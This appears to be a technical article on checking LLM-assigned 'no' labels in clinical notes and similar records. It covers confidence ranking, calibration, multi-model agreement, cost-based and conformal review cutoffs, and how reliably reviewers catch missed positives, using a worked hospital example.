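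The evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence ranks its predictions well. Sun and colleagues conclude that it does, but they measured whether positives scored higher than negatives across the whole dataset, and a model can do well on that measure mostly by getting its labels right. GPT-5-nano gave the same level of confidence throughout and still scored between 0.81 and 0.83 out of 1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence failed a validity test in all seven frontier models examined.

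LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs can serve as a score. Three "yes" answers in ten runs give a score of 0.3, and ten "no" answers give 0. The best-known test on predicted negatives used models that are now old. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024), GPT-4o read 500 Boston police narratives ten times each for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness, and answered positive, inconclusive or negative. Where all ten runs were negative, the human label was also negative in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. The ten answers varied more where the majority label disagreed with the human one, even among the negatives alone.

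The team had deliberately filled the 500 narratives with likely positives, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary police files. Unanimity also depends heavily on the prompt. The small model Llama 8B was unanimously negative on only 12% to 15% of 4,000 narratives when given the instructions written for human coders, but on 81% to 91% with a prompt written for the models. A model may also misread a note the same way ten times, in which case the missed positive gets the lowest possible score.

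Repeated runs are expensive compared with the other methods. Goodman and colleagues measured a cost of three cents a note, so nine more runs on each of the hospital's 6,900 negatives would cost about $1,860. That would pay staff to reread another 2,200 to 3,000 notes. Hu also found that agreement over five runs was worse than token probabilities at ranking errors.

Sun and colleagues made ten calls per case with varied prompts and merged the answers using a small statistical model trained on labelled examples. Ten rewordings of the question improved the ranking in only 9 of the 25 combinations, and ten separate sub-questions improved it in 4. Most of the gains were for weak models. For models above about 90% accuracy, the extra calls tended to make the ranking worse.

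**Disagreement between several models** can reveal errors that one model would repeat, because different models may make different mistakes. This method doesn't need access to probabilities, but it misses mistakes that the models share, as the merchant-matching study below shows.

A team can show a model the first answer and ask whether it is correct, instead of asking the question again. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* does this with the same model and uses the probability of "True" as the score. Brunello and colleagues ordered their logic translations on a cruder scale of the same kind, with the verdicts "?", "no" and "yes". A simulated perfect reviewer following that order reached 90% accuracy after reading 5% of the items on MALLS and about 20% on FOLIO, again partly because of the model's own repairs.

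Brunello and colleagues also tried putting the longest sentences or formulas first, which requires no judgement from a model, but this brought far fewer errors forward than the verdicts did. The verdicts may work less well on clinical notes, because checking a "no" means searching the whole note again for something the first model overlooked, rather than comparing a formula with a single sentence.

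### Calibration is different from ranking

Scores can be poorly calibrated, meaning they are inaccurate as probabilities, and still rank wrong labels ahead of right ones. The hospital's invented scores average 0.10 over the predicted negatives, which suggests about 690 missed patients instead of the actual 1,200. They still rank the notes well enough to double the number of misses found.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. Applied to the scores of predicted negatives, it becomes

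calibration error = Σ (notes in bin / all notes) × |average score in bin − share truly positive in bin|

For the four bands, the gaps are 0.12, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.07, and the calibration error is about 0.07. Zero would be perfect.

Rankings are commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label is ranked as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The ranking of the hospital's negatives scores about 0.74 if notes in the same band count as tied.

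*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) shows how far a model's stated confidence can diverge from its accuracy. Four LLMs sorted 1,000 IT support tickets into eight categories, with and without examples in the prompt, and stated their confidence each time. Calibration error ranged from 0.332 to 0.594 across the eight set-ups. In one of them, GPT-4o-mini stated a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket, but only 45.9% of its answers were right.

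Gupta then used 500 other tickets per set-up to learn how often predictions at each confidence level were correct. This recalibration cut the calibration error to between 0.014 and 0.049, but changed AUROC by no more than 0.007. GPT-4o-mini's confidence went from 1.000 to 0.480 on every ticket. The new score was well calibrated because it was close to the model's true accuracy. But its AUROC was still 0.5, so it gave a reviewer no basis for choosing which ticket to open first.

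The share of the eight set-ups giving the same answer had an AUROC of 0.590 to 0.773 and beat stated confidence in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, where stated confidence scored 0.664 and agreement 0.590. The conditions were hard for the models because the prompts did not define the categories, and the best set-up was right on only 47.7% of tickets. The task also had eight categories and therefore no predicted negatives, so the results are only weak evidence of how well stated confidence would rank "no" labels.

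A simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T, chosen on records with known answers. With T = 4, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.15. Hu needed values of T between 2.7 and 9.0 because all six LLMs were overconfident. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the items. Before correction, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model, although it ranked errors less well.

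A team that is only choosing which notes to read next can therefore use badly calibrated scores. It needs calibrated scores to predict how many misses remain or to decide where to stop reading, and it has to check the calibration on its own records. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, special training lowered the calibration error of confidence averaged over repeated runs from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of task, but the error on unfamiliar kinds was still 18.2 points after training.

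### Why both need measuring among the negatives

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes confidence calibration, which is measured only on the probability of the chosen class, from classwise calibration, which is measured for each class separately. Confidence calibration puts a "yes" at 90% and a "no" at 90% in the same bin, although one may be much more reliable than the other.

Loon Lens is a commercial tool that screens papers for literature reviews and rates its confidence in each decision. *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening* (Disher, Janoudi and Rada, 2024) compared its decisions on 3,796 records with those of human reviewers. Records with low or medium confidence made up 5.1% of the total and contained 60.6% of the errors. The AUROC was 0.86, and a statistical model that converted the four confidence ratings into probabilities of error was almost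 perfectly calibrated. We can calculate the counts for each label from the published rates.

| Confidence | "Include" labels | Wrong | "Exclude" labels | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93 | 69 (74%) | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Medium | 52 | 33 (63%) | 34 | 0 |
| High | 76 | 33 (43%) | 593 | 2 (0.3%) |
| Very high | 230 | 32 (14%) | 2,703 | 0 |

Nearly all the errors were false positives. Reviewing the 194 records with low or medium confidence would correct 102 of them and recover only one missed paper. The model excluded the other two missed papers with high confidence, and a reviewer would have to read another 593 exclusions to find them. The ratings may still rank exclusions well, since none of the misses had very high confidence, but three misses are too few to tell.

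The calibration was good only because it was averaged over inclusions and exclusions. The statistical model gave every low-confidence decision a 65% chance of being wrong, but only 1 of the 15 low-confidence exclusions was wrong. It gave very-high-confidence decisions a 1% chance, but 14% of the very-high-confidence inclusions were wrong. A team that wanted to find as many errors as possible should have read every inclusion before any exclusion, whatever the rating. The 60.6% figure was almost useless to a team worried about missed papers.

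A newer example comes from Hu's results, where OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones. If a perfect reviewer checked the least confident half of its decisions, 24.7% of the other half would still be wrong, compared with 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, which had a higher overall calibration error.

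A reviewer needs the items divided by the model's label. Hu divided them by whether they were truly harmful, which nobody knows before reading them. The published error rates imply that about 37% of OLMo's "do not flag" labels were wrong, and a reviewer needs to know whether the wrong ones can be identified from their scores. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) puts predicted positives and predicted negatives in separate bins. It points out that when most scores are close to zero, dividing all the scores into bins with equal numbers of items produces many nearly identical bins at the bottom and a very wide one at the top, which mixes hesitant and confident predictions.

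Measuring either property among negatives requires a sample with enough misses. If the hospital rereads 300 random negatives, it can expect about 52 misses at 40% prevalence, which is enough for a rough comparison of the bands, but only five at 5% prevalence.

### Confident misses that the models share

Confidence scores do not help reviewers find a wrong "no" that looks just like a right one, and adding a second model may not help either. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, tested two recent models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,000 payment records that experts had already labelled. For each record, each model saw about 20 candidate merchants and either picked one, with a confidence, or answered that none matched. If both picked the same merchant with a confidence of at least 0.86, and the name and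 address passed some checks, the system accepted the match. If neither had an acceptable pick with a confidence of at least 0.80, it accepted "no match". It queued the remaining records for human review.

| Outcome | Records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree on a merchant | 938 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Both models agree on "no match" | 695 | 46 (6.6%) |
| Sent to human review | 367 | Not yet labelled |

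96.9% of the accepted labels were right, but 46 of the 51 errors were false "no match" labels. The models agreed on those 46, so none of them was among the 367 records queued for human review.

Changing the confidence threshold would not have helped, because all 46 remained "no match" even with the threshold at zero. In 43 of them, both models had returned a blank. A blank did not require a confidence figure, so these answers could not be ranked by confidence. By contrast, raising the lower threshold from 0.80 to 0.86 would have turned 64 more records into "no match" labels, 40 of them wrong. In each of those, at least one model had picked a merchant with low confidence. These rejected picks are good candidates for review, so software should keep the original pick and its confidence instead of recording only the final "no".

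Requiring the two models to agree removed some misses. On its own, Muse would have produced 88 false "no match" labels and Gemma 69, out of 1,304 records that had a match. They shared 46 of these mistakes, roughly ten times the five or so expected if their mistakes had been independent (88 × 69 / 1,304). Some overlap was inevitable, because some records are harder for any reader and both models saw the same list of candidates. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in peer review, where different LLMs reviewing the same research paper overlapped more in their points than human reviewers did. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

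Two more models would have recovered some of the 46 shared misses. GPT OSS 120B picked a correct merchant for 14 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 16. Together they covered 22, leaving 24 that all four models missed. A team could send a "no match" to review whenever either extra model disputed it, but the queue would also include any correct "no match" labels that they disputed. Some of the 24 may be mistakes in the reference standard, since Huang and colleagues had no record of how the experts made their original judgments.

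Huang and colleagues recommend auditing the accepted labels, especially the negatives, as well as reviewing the disagreements. For the hospital, this means reading a random sample of even the lowest-scoring notes. A person would have to read about 14 of these notes to find one of the 175 missed patients.

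## Setting the review cutoff

A ranking gives the order in which staff should read the predicted negatives, but not the point at which they should stop. Suppose the hospital now has a calibrated score that is better than the one in the previous section. The 6,900 predicted negatives still include 1,200 missed patients.

| Score | Notes | Missed patients | Share missed | Notes read per miss found | Misses found by reading down to here |
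|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 800 | 360 | 45% | 2.2 | 360 (30%) |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 900 | 315 | 35% | 2.9 | 675 (56%) |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 4 | 925 (77%) |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1,200 | 180 | 15% | 6.7 | 1,105 (92%) |
| Under 0.1 | 3,000 | 95 | 3.2% | 32 | 1,200 (100%) |

The review cutoff is the score below which staff accept every predicted negative without reading the item. The right cutoff depends on how much time a review takes, how much harm a missed positive does, and what else the staff could be reading.

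### Chow's rule and the two-cutoff policy

The theory is much older than LLMs. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. Chow called this "rejecting" the item, which in practice usually means passing it to a person.

Let a wrong label cost 1 and a review cost c. If an item has probability p of being positive, the better of the two labels is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), meaning the smaller of p and 1 − p. A person should decide whenever that probability is greater than c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, write the rule out for yes-or-no labels:

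- label yes if p > 1 − c;
- label no if p < c;
- send the item to a person if p is between c and 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the model's label stands without review when the predicted probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, no case is worth reviewing, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

The exact probability matters only near a cutoff. With c = 0.2, an item at 0.88 and one at 0.96 both get a "yes". Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to avoid estimating probabilities. They train one classifier to answer yes whenever p is above c and another to answer yes only when p is above 1 − c, then reject the items on which the two disagree. A team whose LLM returns no score could try something similar with a lenient prompt and a strict one, but it would have to measure the level of risk each prompt corresponds to.

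Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, treat the two cutoffs as separate settings. Records below the lower cutoff become automatic negatives, records at or above the upper cutoff become automatic positives, and people read the rest. If the scores are calibrated and the reviewers perfect, then

expected missed positives = sum of p over all records below the lower cutoff;

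expected false positives = sum of (1 − p) over all records at or above the upper cutoff;

review load = number of records from the lower cutoff up to the upper one.

With a lower cutoff of 0.2 and an upper cutoff of 0.5, the hospital's staff would read 2,700 notes and leave 275 misses among the other 4,200 negatives.

When false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the value of a perfect review is the chance that the record's more likely label is wrong. This is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is yes. It is highest at 0.5, so a team that can review only some records should read those closest to 0.5 on either side. If the team instead wants to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the most valuable reviews no longer centre on 0.5. Muric and Minton cite a result that the classification threshold with the best F1 equals half that F1. For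 example, if a model's best possible F1 is 0.80, the team should label records yes from 0.40 upwards.

Muric and Minton's stated objective counts expected true positives, whether the model or a person finds them, so a team could maximise it by labelling every record positive and reviewing almost nothing. They avoid this in their simulations by keeping the upper cutoff at 0.5 or above, and they note that a team can count all correct labels instead.

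In one of those simulations, 10,000 records had scores clustered near 0 and 1, and the highest F1 from reviewing at most 20% of them was about 0.93. Precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall rose more slowly. Muric and Minton applied the method to their own record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers for those pairs, so the estimate holds only if the scores are calibrated. The hospital's scores in the previous section were not calibrated.

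Returns from review diminish as the cutoff falls. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, Chow's results imply that if we plot errors against rejections, the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold there. Another 100 reviews therefore remove about 25 of the hospital's errors around a score of 0.25, but only about 3 around 0.03.

### When a predicted negative is worth reading

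The two errors rarely cost the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose whichever label has the lowest expected cost. Write M for the cost of a miss, F for the cost of a false positive and R for the cost of a review. A "no" left in place has an expected cost of p × M. A perfect review costs R and leaves no error. Staff should therefore check a predicted negative when

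p × M > R, or p > R / M.

If a miss costs as much as five reviews, the cutoff is 0.2; if it costs as much as ten, the cutoff is 0.1. By the same reasoning, a predicted positive is worth checking when (1 − p) × F > R, so the upper cutoff is 1 − R / F. If a miss costs as much as ten reviews and a false positive as much as two, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.5. The best policy is then to check predicted negatives down to 0.1 and no predicted positives, even though some of the positives are nearly as doubtful as the most doubtful negatives.

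At the wages Goodman and colleagues measured, $0.63 to $0.83 a note, a cutoff of 0.1 implies that missing a patient costs the hospital no more than about $6 to $8. If a miss costs $100, the cutoff falls below 0.01 and staff should read most of the pile. Hospitals that stop much earlier usually do so because nobody is free to read, so the cost of a review should be based on the value of the other work the reviewer would have done in that time.

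Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper, includes them by assuming that a reviewed item is still wrong with probability r. Review then has the lower expected cost when

q < 1 − r − R / M

where q is the chance that the model's answer is right. For a predicted negative, q is 1 − p, so the condition becomes p > R / M + r. If a miss costs ten reviews and r is 0.05, the cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If R / M + r reaches 1, no answer is worth reviewing, however doubtful it is.

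A single value of r is a rough fit for predicted negatives. It implies that a pile with 3% errors would have 5% after someone had read it, which can happen only if the reader spoils correct labels. It is better to separate the two kinds of mistake. Let s be the share of misses that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct "no" labels that the reviewer wrongly changes to "yes". A review is worthwhile when

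p × s × M − (1 − p) × f × F > R

or, solving for p, when

p > (R + f × F) / (s × M + f × F).

Suppose again that avoiding a miss is worth ten reviews and avoiding a false positive is worth two, and that reviewers catch 80% of misses and wrongly change 2% of correct labels. The cutoff rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. The reviewers' mistakes greatly reduce the benefit of checking the bottom band. Among its 3,000 notes, they would find 76 of the 95 missed patients but add 58 false positives, so the hospital would have only 18 fewer errors after 125 hours of reading.

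### When to switch to the predicted positives

With perfect reviewers, a cutoff of 0.2 requires 2,700 reviews, or about 113 hours, and recovers 77% of the misses. A cutoff of 0.1 requires 3,900 reviews, or about 163 hours, and recovers 92%. Reading the remaining 3,000 notes would take the hospital another 125 hours and find 95 more patients.

An average over the whole pile can hide how few misses those last reviews find. Staff would read 5.8 notes per miss found overall, but 32 in the bottom band. At the wages Goodman and colleagues give, finding each missed patient costs $20 to $26 in that band, compared with $4 to $6 in the band above. A team considering a lower cutoff should therefore judge it by what the extra reviews alone would find.

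After reviewing the negatives down to 0.1, staff should switch to the predicted positives, unless a miss does more than about three times the harm of a false positive. Of the hospital's 3,100 "yes" labels, 300 (9.7%) are wrong, while the error rate in the bottom band of negatives is 3.2%. Reviewing 3,000 randomly chosen positives would therefore correct about 290 errors, compared with 95 for the same number of reviews in the bottom band.

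If the positives have scores too, staff should review some of them much earlier. Suppose 200 positives score between 0.5 and 0.6. About 90 of those would be wrong, so staff should read them alongside the negatives in the top band. The other 2,900 positives would contain about 210 errors, or 7%, and would still be a better target than the lowest-scoring negatives.

*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a cheap model that can pass queries to a better judge, with a separate confidence cutoff for each label. At the best setting, the chance of error right at the cutoff is the same for every label, except for labels where the judge should see everything or nothing. If staff are reading negatives with a 3% chance of error while positives with a 10% chance go unread, reading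 those positives instead removes more errors with the same number of reviews.

When reviewers also make mistakes, the first model's error rate minus the reviewers' error rate should be the same at the cutoff for positives and negatives. For instance, if reviewers are wrong about 6% of negatives and 1% of positives, a negative with a 15% chance of error is as worth reviewing as a positive with a 10% chance, because the difference is 9 percentage points for both. The proof assumes that the reviewers' error rate does not depend on the first model's confidence. This is doubtful for clinical notes, because a vague note is hard for both the model and the reviewers.

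### A budget, a target or a cost ratio

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the cost of a review can be hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error. Few hospitals, for example, can express the harm of a missed diagnosis in staff time. The paper compares three ways to set up the problem, which are to fix the cost of a review, the highest tolerable error rate among the accepted labels, or the share of labels that the system must accept unreviewed. All three lead to the same kind of rule, in which people review every record above some risk threshold, accept the labels of those below it, and choose at random among those exactly at it.

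The ways of choosing a cutoff therefore differ only in where staff stop reading. If a cutoff in the table falls partway through a band, staff read a random part of that band. The recall target is a common fourth option.

| Rule for stopping | Notes read | Staff time | Missed patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 100 hours | 2,400 | 100 hours | 850 |
| Find 95% of all patients with the diagnosis | 3,200 | 133 hours | 1,000 |
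| Leave at most 5% of unread "no" labels wrong | 3,350 | 140 hours | About 1,020 |
| Treat a miss as costing ten reviews | 3,900 | 163 hours | 1,105 |

A fixed budget is the easiest rule to follow, because it needs only the ranking and not calibrated scores. But it still implies how much staff time a missed patient is worth. If the hospital stops after 2,400 notes when reading more would find one patient in every four notes, it is treating a missed patient as worth less than ten minutes of staff time. A manager who thinks a missed patient is worth more than that has a good argument for a larger budget.

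Recall targets suit literature screening and law, where someone may have to defend the completeness of the result. But the last few percentage points of recall can require much more reading. Raising the hospital's target from 95% to 99% would increase the reading from 3,200 notes to about 5,640, or from 133 hours to 235. The team also has to estimate how many positives lie below the cutoff, using either calibrated scores or a random sample of the unread notes.

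A hospital that wants no more than 5% of its unread "no" labels to be wrong should set the cutoff above 0.05. Only 3.2% of the labels on the 3,000 notes in the bottom band are wrong, so staff can leave another 550 notes unread from the band above, where 15% are wrong, and still meet the target. Franc and colleagues derive the general result that the cutoff is at least as high as the target error rate, because safe records below the cutoff offset riskier ones near it. The same averaging could hide a group of patients whose "no" labels are much less reliable than the target suggests.

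A team can also use earlier work to predict how many positives further reading will find. *Predicting Annotation Yield in Artificial Intelligence-Ranked Electronic Health Record Cohorts* describes a "screening-saturation" model for notes that an older kind of classifier had ranked by the likelihood of status epilepticus, a dangerously long seizure, in children. The model estimates what proportion of the true positives remains below any given score. Of four versions fitted on notes from 2013 and tested on notes from 2020, a polynomial curve best balanced accuracy and simplicity. In simulation, stopping rules based on the predictions captured 80% of positives after people had read 16.6% of the notes, nearly five times the yield of random reading. Missing the other 20% would be unacceptable for most literature reviews, but the curve lets managers estimate what another week of reading would find.

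Lonkar combines several of these rules. The team minimises expected cost, subject to a limit on the number of reviews and to maximum error rates for the most critical items. It chooses the cutoff on one set of records with known answers, then tests it once on another. If no cutoff meets every condition, the team should conclude that the system is not ready to run with so little review, rather than relax the conditions after seeing the test errors.

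### Lowering the classification threshold instead

So far the alternative to reviewing a "no" has been to leave it in place. The hospital could also change it to "yes" unread. If neither label gets a review, Elkan's principle puts the classification threshold at

F / (F + M).

When a miss is five times as bad as a false positive, the break-even probability for relabelling a negative as positive is 1/6, or about 0.17. The table compares reviewing the 2,700 negatives that score 0.2 or more with relabelling them all without review.

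| | Leave as "no" | Relabel as "yes" | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 0 hours | 0 hours | 113 hours |
| Patients on the list | 3,100 | 5,800 | 4,025 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| PPV | 90% | 64% | 93% |

Relabelling finds the same 925 patients without using staff time, but it also puts 1,775 people without the diagnosis on the list. Review takes 113 hours and keeps those people off. It is justified if avoiding a false positive is worth more than about one and a half reviews, for example because a doctor would otherwise have to call each patient. It wastes time if someone will read every positive at the next stage anyway, as in most literature screening.

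The earlier rule, p > R / M, can therefore overstate the value of a review. If relabelling is possible, a perfect review is worth the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F. When a false positive costs less than a review (F < R), no record is worth reviewing, and the team should lower the threshold instead. The relabelled records need to stay identifiable, since anyone who later checks the list should start with them.

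### Separate cutoffs for "yes" and "no"

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that when the probabilities are wrong, a single confidence cutoff can accept items that a person should check and send for review items that the model had right. They propose a separate cutoff for each label, so that a team can require more confidence for a label whose scores are too high. Low-confidence inclusions from Loon Lens, the literature-screening tool in the previous section, were mostly wrong and its low-confidence exclusions were mostly right, so a single cutoff for both labels would waste much of the reviewers' time.

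Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on optical and radar images of farmland with five kinds of land cover. Separate cutoffs gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%, with both classifiers tested. However, the team set the cutoffs on the same test data it used to measure accuracy. Separate cutoffs will always do at least as well as a single cutoff in such a test, because they can all be set to the same value. The advantage would probably be smaller on new data.

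Charalampakos and colleagues had a small Gemma 3 model classify texts and pass its doubtful answers to a larger one, with a separate confidence cutoff for each label. They kept a separate test set. On film reviews, this approach matched the larger model's 90% accuracy with 82% less computation. On fake news, it reached 88% accuracy, against 90% for the larger model, with about 46% less computation. The methods it was compared with took their confidence scores from a different source, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from having separate cutoffs.

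**Conformal prediction** sets cutoffs with a statistical guarantee and does not require calibrated scores. The team takes records with known answers and notes the probability the model gave each record's true label. For a 90% guarantee, it finds the cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For every new record, it keeps each label whose probability reaches that cutoff. The system accepts the label if exactly one is kept, and a person decides if both or neither are.

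The guarantee is that the remaining labels include the true one at least 90% of the time, averaged over all records. When positives are rare, a system can meet this guarantee while excluding the true label for nearly all of them, because negatives make up most of the average. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measured this on 15 datasets on subjects such as fraud, illness and machine failure. With a 90% target, the remaining labels included the true one for only 30.5% of the rarer class on average. On one dataset of truck-component failures, the figure was 0.8% with one family of models.

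The remedy is to calculate a separate level for each class, which raised the average for the rarer class to 92.2%. For predicted negatives, this means collecting records known to be positive and setting the review cutoff so that about 90% of them score at or above it. With 99 known positives, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest of their scores. At most 10% of future positives should then become automatic negatives. In the hospital's example, the cutoff would be about 0.25, and staff would read about 2,200 of the predicted negatives.

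The recipe needs at least 9 positives for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. To find 99 positives, staff would have to read about 250 random notes at 40% prevalence and about 2,000 at 5%. The new records must come from the same source as the old ones, so that the two sets are statistically interchangeable. The guarantee limits the share of positives that the system dismisses. It doesn't limit the share of "no" labels that are wrong, which still depends on prevalence.

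Protecting the rarer class also takes more staff. In Singh and colleagues' test, it raised the share of records sent to a person from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version that took costs into account, counting a false positive as 1 and a miss as 10, sent 71.9% and had an average cost of 0.021 per record. An average that low is possible only if reviews cost almost nothing. When each review cost 0.5, the average was 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a cost-based threshold without review. The savings lasted as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. The test used tables of numbers and categories rather than text, and none of the models was an LLM, so the effects may differ in size for clinical notes.

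### Scores that allow only a few cutoffs

All of this assumes that a team can put the cutoff where it likes, but LLMs often give only a handful of different scores. In *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*, Nykvist, Macura and colleagues (2025) used three GPT models from 2023 to estimate the probability that each of nearly 12,000 papers belonged in a review on charging electric vehicles. The estimates were generally in steps of 0.1. The table compares the results for the newest model, an early version of GPT-4, with the papers that people included after reading the full texts.

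| Cutoff | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 100% |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 changed almost nothing, but moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 lost 47% of the relevant papers, because nearly half of them scored 0.8. A team that could read only some of the papers with that score would have no basis for choosing among them.

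Franc and colleagues' random choice among ties at least lets the team use its whole budget. The team can read a random sample of the tied papers and use the results to estimate how many positives remain in the rest. Ordering the tied papers by a second score, such as the token probability or the share of repeated runs that answered yes, may work better. With conformal cutoffs, ties usually lead to more reviewing than the guarantee requires, because the whole tied group has to fall on one side of the cutoff.

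### When the data, the model or the workload changes

A cutoff that is safe for one version of a model can also be unsafe for another. Of the three models Nykvist and colleagues tested, the oldest made its first wrong exclusion at a cutoff of 0.4 and the two newer ones at 0.7. A team that had tested a newer model and chosen 0.6 would have lost relevant papers by using that cutoff with the oldest. The safe cutoff also depended on the reference standard. When Nykvist and colleagues judged the newest model against human decisions on titles and abstracts, instead of the final inclusions, the first errors appeared at 0.1. They knew which cutoffs were safe only because people had already screened every paper, and they conclude that reviewers still need a reliable way to choose the cutoff in advance.

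A change in prevalence can spoil a cutoff even if the model stays the same. Suppose the hospital applies its calibrated score to a new group of patients, of whom 5% have the diagnosis instead of 40%, and that the notes of patients with and without it look the same as before. Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

The prevalence odds fall from 0.67 to 0.053, so all the odds shrink by a factor of about 13. A note with a score of 0.2 now has only a 2% chance of being positive, and one with a score of 0.5 has a 7% chance. If one miss is as bad as having to do five reviews, none of the predicted negatives is now worth reading. The notes with a 20% chance of being positive now score about 0.76, so they are among the predicted positives. If prevalence rose instead, the old cutoff would leave more misses unread than the hospital expected.

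The cost of a review also varies with the workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a system that queues an LLM's doubtful answers for experts. The system sends an answer to an expert only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes for later cases, so the cutoff depends on the length of the queue. In one test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but greatly reduced costs when they were slower. For the hospital, this might mean reading down to 0.1 in a quiet week but only to 0.2 when notes are piling up.

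The system also has to learn how reliable each confidence level is, and it learns the right answer only for cases that an expert reviews. If the first few reviewed answers at some level happen to be right, the system starts accepting that level unread and never gets the corrections that would fix its estimate, so a bad cutoff can become permanent. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a pessimistic estimate of the LLM's accuracy at each level, which rises only as reviews accumulate. But their method assumes that the accuracy at each level stays constant. If the model or the notes change after staff have stopped reviewing a level, the hospital will find out only if staff still read a random sample of cases from below the cutoff.

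## How reliably people catch a wrong negative

The previous section assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the misses they read. In the experiments below, people catch anywhere from about one in five positives to more than nine in ten. The hospital controls some of the factors that affect this share, such as what reviewers see on the screen and what else is in their queue.

### Why a "no" is harder to check than a "yes"

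If the model quotes a sentence about iron deficiency anaemia, a reader only has to check that the sentence describes this patient and doesn't rule out the diagnosis. To confirm a "no", she has to read the whole note. She can stop early only if she finds that the "no" is wrong, and most are right.

Reviewers may recheck only the errors that come with evidence. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 quoted evidence for every symptom it reported, and the researchers used the quotations to recheck all 83 apparent false positives. They did not recheck the 22 apparent misses because a missing label came with no evidence to examine.

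A quotation makes a "yes" quicker to check, but someone still has to read it. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) asked three models which stages of cancer 200 clinical trials accepted, and required a word-for-word quotation from the abstract. In 83% to 91% of runs, the model gave a quotation that was in the abstract. But LLM judges shown only the label and the quotation rated the quotation as supporting the label in 48% to 79% of cases.

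LLMs that check other models' work have the same difficulty with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges transcripts of medical consultations and notes written from them. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, and others contained an added or altered one. The test was whether a judge rated the flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, and guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest this is because an omission leaves the judge no text to examine.

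People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But physicians in an experiment are probably more careful than staff working through a long queue. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) examined labels from annotators who had each marked large batches of text for what it revealed about the speaker, such as being male or vegetarian. The labels they applied were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. These figures come from texts chosen because of disagreements, so recall over the whole collection was probably higher.

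### Giving the reader something to check

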